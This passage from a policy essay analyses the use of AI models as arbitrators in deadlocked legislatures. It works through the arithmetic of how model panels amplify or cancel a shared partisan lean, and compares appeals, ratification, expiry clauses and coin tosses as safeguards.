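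The arithmetic supports them only when the leans point in different directions. Take three independent models that each favour the same party 60 per cent of the time. That party wins the case if all three support it, which happens 0.6³ = 21.6 per cent of the time, or if exactly two do, which happens 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2 per cent of the time. Its chance of winning is therefore

0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

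The panel favours the party more than any of its members does, and adding models makes matters worse.

| Independent models, each with a 60–40 lean | Favoured party's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% |
| 9 | about 73% |
| 25 | about 85% |
| 101 | about 98% |

This is the Condorcet jury theorem working in reverse. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. The same mathematics strengthens a shared bias, because a large panel removes random variation and leaves what its members have in common.

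If the three models instead favour the party 60, 50 and 40 per cent of the time, the opposite leans cancel, and a majority of the models supports it in exactly 50 per cent of cases. All three support it in 12 per cent of cases, only the models at 60 and 50 in 18 per cent, only those at 60 and 40 in 12 per cent, and only those at 50 and 40 in 8 per cent.

Real models are not independent, which weakens both effects. If three models always agreed, a panel of them would have the same 60 per cent lean as each model alone. For three similar models with that lean, the figure would fall between 60 and 64.8 per cent.

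The Lemon disputes provide a small test of the claim. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 agreed in ruling for the consumer in four of the 99 cases. ChatGPT ruled for the consumer in three, so it could have provided a second vote in at most three more. A majority of the three models would therefore have ruled for the consumer in four to seven cases, compared with 14 for Opus 4.7 alone. Two of the three are versions of the same model, and a more varied panel might have decided differently. But all three leaned heavily towards the company under these instructions, so voting among them would not have removed the lean.

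The effect of a shared lean also depends on how the operator combines the models' answers. If the dispute is about a sum of money, the operator can average the models' figures. If three models are each $10 million too generous, their average is also $10 million too generous, so averaging preserves the shared lean without increasing it. A majority vote between two final offers, however, can increase the lean.

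One clear advantage of panels is that they limit what any single developer can do. If two of the three models are even-handed and a developer gives the third a 60–40 lean, the favoured party wins 55 per cent of the time, half the advantage it would have if that model decided alone. Even if the third model always voted for it, the party would win only 75 per cent of cases. This protection depends on the models coming from separate developers that one government cannot pressure at once.

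To build a balanced panel, someone has to measure each candidate model's lean, pair the model with one that leans the opposite way, and check again after every update. If the model at 40 per cent moved to 50, the panel would favour one party 55 per cent of the time. A panel therefore needs testing and a right to challenge as much as a single model does.

### Ratification, appeal and expiry

Human ratification can mean that one official signs the award or that the chamber votes on it. If both parties must approve, the AI becomes a mediator. If a single official signs, that person will probably catch an absurd or illegal award but miss a lean. With five disputes a year and a 60–40 lean, the favoured party wins on average one extra case every two years, and the official would have to recognise that case. An official who decides each dispute before reading the AI's draft has a better chance,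 but then the legislature is relying mostly on a human arbitrator.

An appeal helps most when the dispute has a right answer. A court can correct a model that misread a quorum rule. In a dispute of interests, the appeal body would have to replace the model's judgment with its own, and a party would want to know how that body leaned. An appeal can reduce a lean without anyone identifying it. If an appeal body reversed one award in five, whichever side had won, the favoured party's share would fall from 60 per cent to

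0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56 per cent.

Sending the appeal to the same model would achieve very little, since it would bring the same default to the second hearing.

In a tied House, the party that benefits from an AI arbitrator can block its repeal. If the arrangement expires after two years unless both parties renew it, the losing party can leave without its opponent's consent, and the developer has a reason to satisfy both. But the parties would have only about ten rulings to judge by. Even a perfectly fair arbitrator would rule for one party or the other in at least seven of ten cases about a third of the time, so the losing party could easily mistake chance for bias and refuse to renew. The parties could avoid this by basing renewal on fresh swap tests as well as results. The awards themselves could also expire, so that a biased ruling on school spending lasted for one budget.

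### Tossing a coin

A legislature could also settle a deadlock by lot, as happens in some tied elections. A fair coin gives each party an equal chance and has no developer, system prompt or updates. The parties do not need a trusted person to toss it. Each could seal a 0 or a 1 in an envelope, with one party winning if the numbers match and the other if they differ. If either party chooses its number at random, the other cannot improve its odds.

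Tossing a coin also changes how the parties bargain. In final-offer arbitration, a party that makes a more reasonable offer is more likely to win. With a coin, its chance is one half whatever it asks for, so each side does best to ask for as much as it can. A coin is therefore better suited to questions with two fixed answers, such as which party's candidate becomes speaker, than to the size of a budget. For a budget, the rules could require both offers to fall within 5 per cent of the previous year's figure. If that was $500 million, the toss would choose between $475 million and $525 million. This limit would favour whichever side was happier with last year's spending, but everyone would know that in advance.

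An AI arbitrator has to be better than a coin toss to be worth its risks. It can reward moderation and respond to evidence, and in disputes of rights the parties can check whether it has done so. In disputes of interests, a party that cannot tell whether the rulings depend on its arguments or on the model's default would have good reason to prefer the coin toss.
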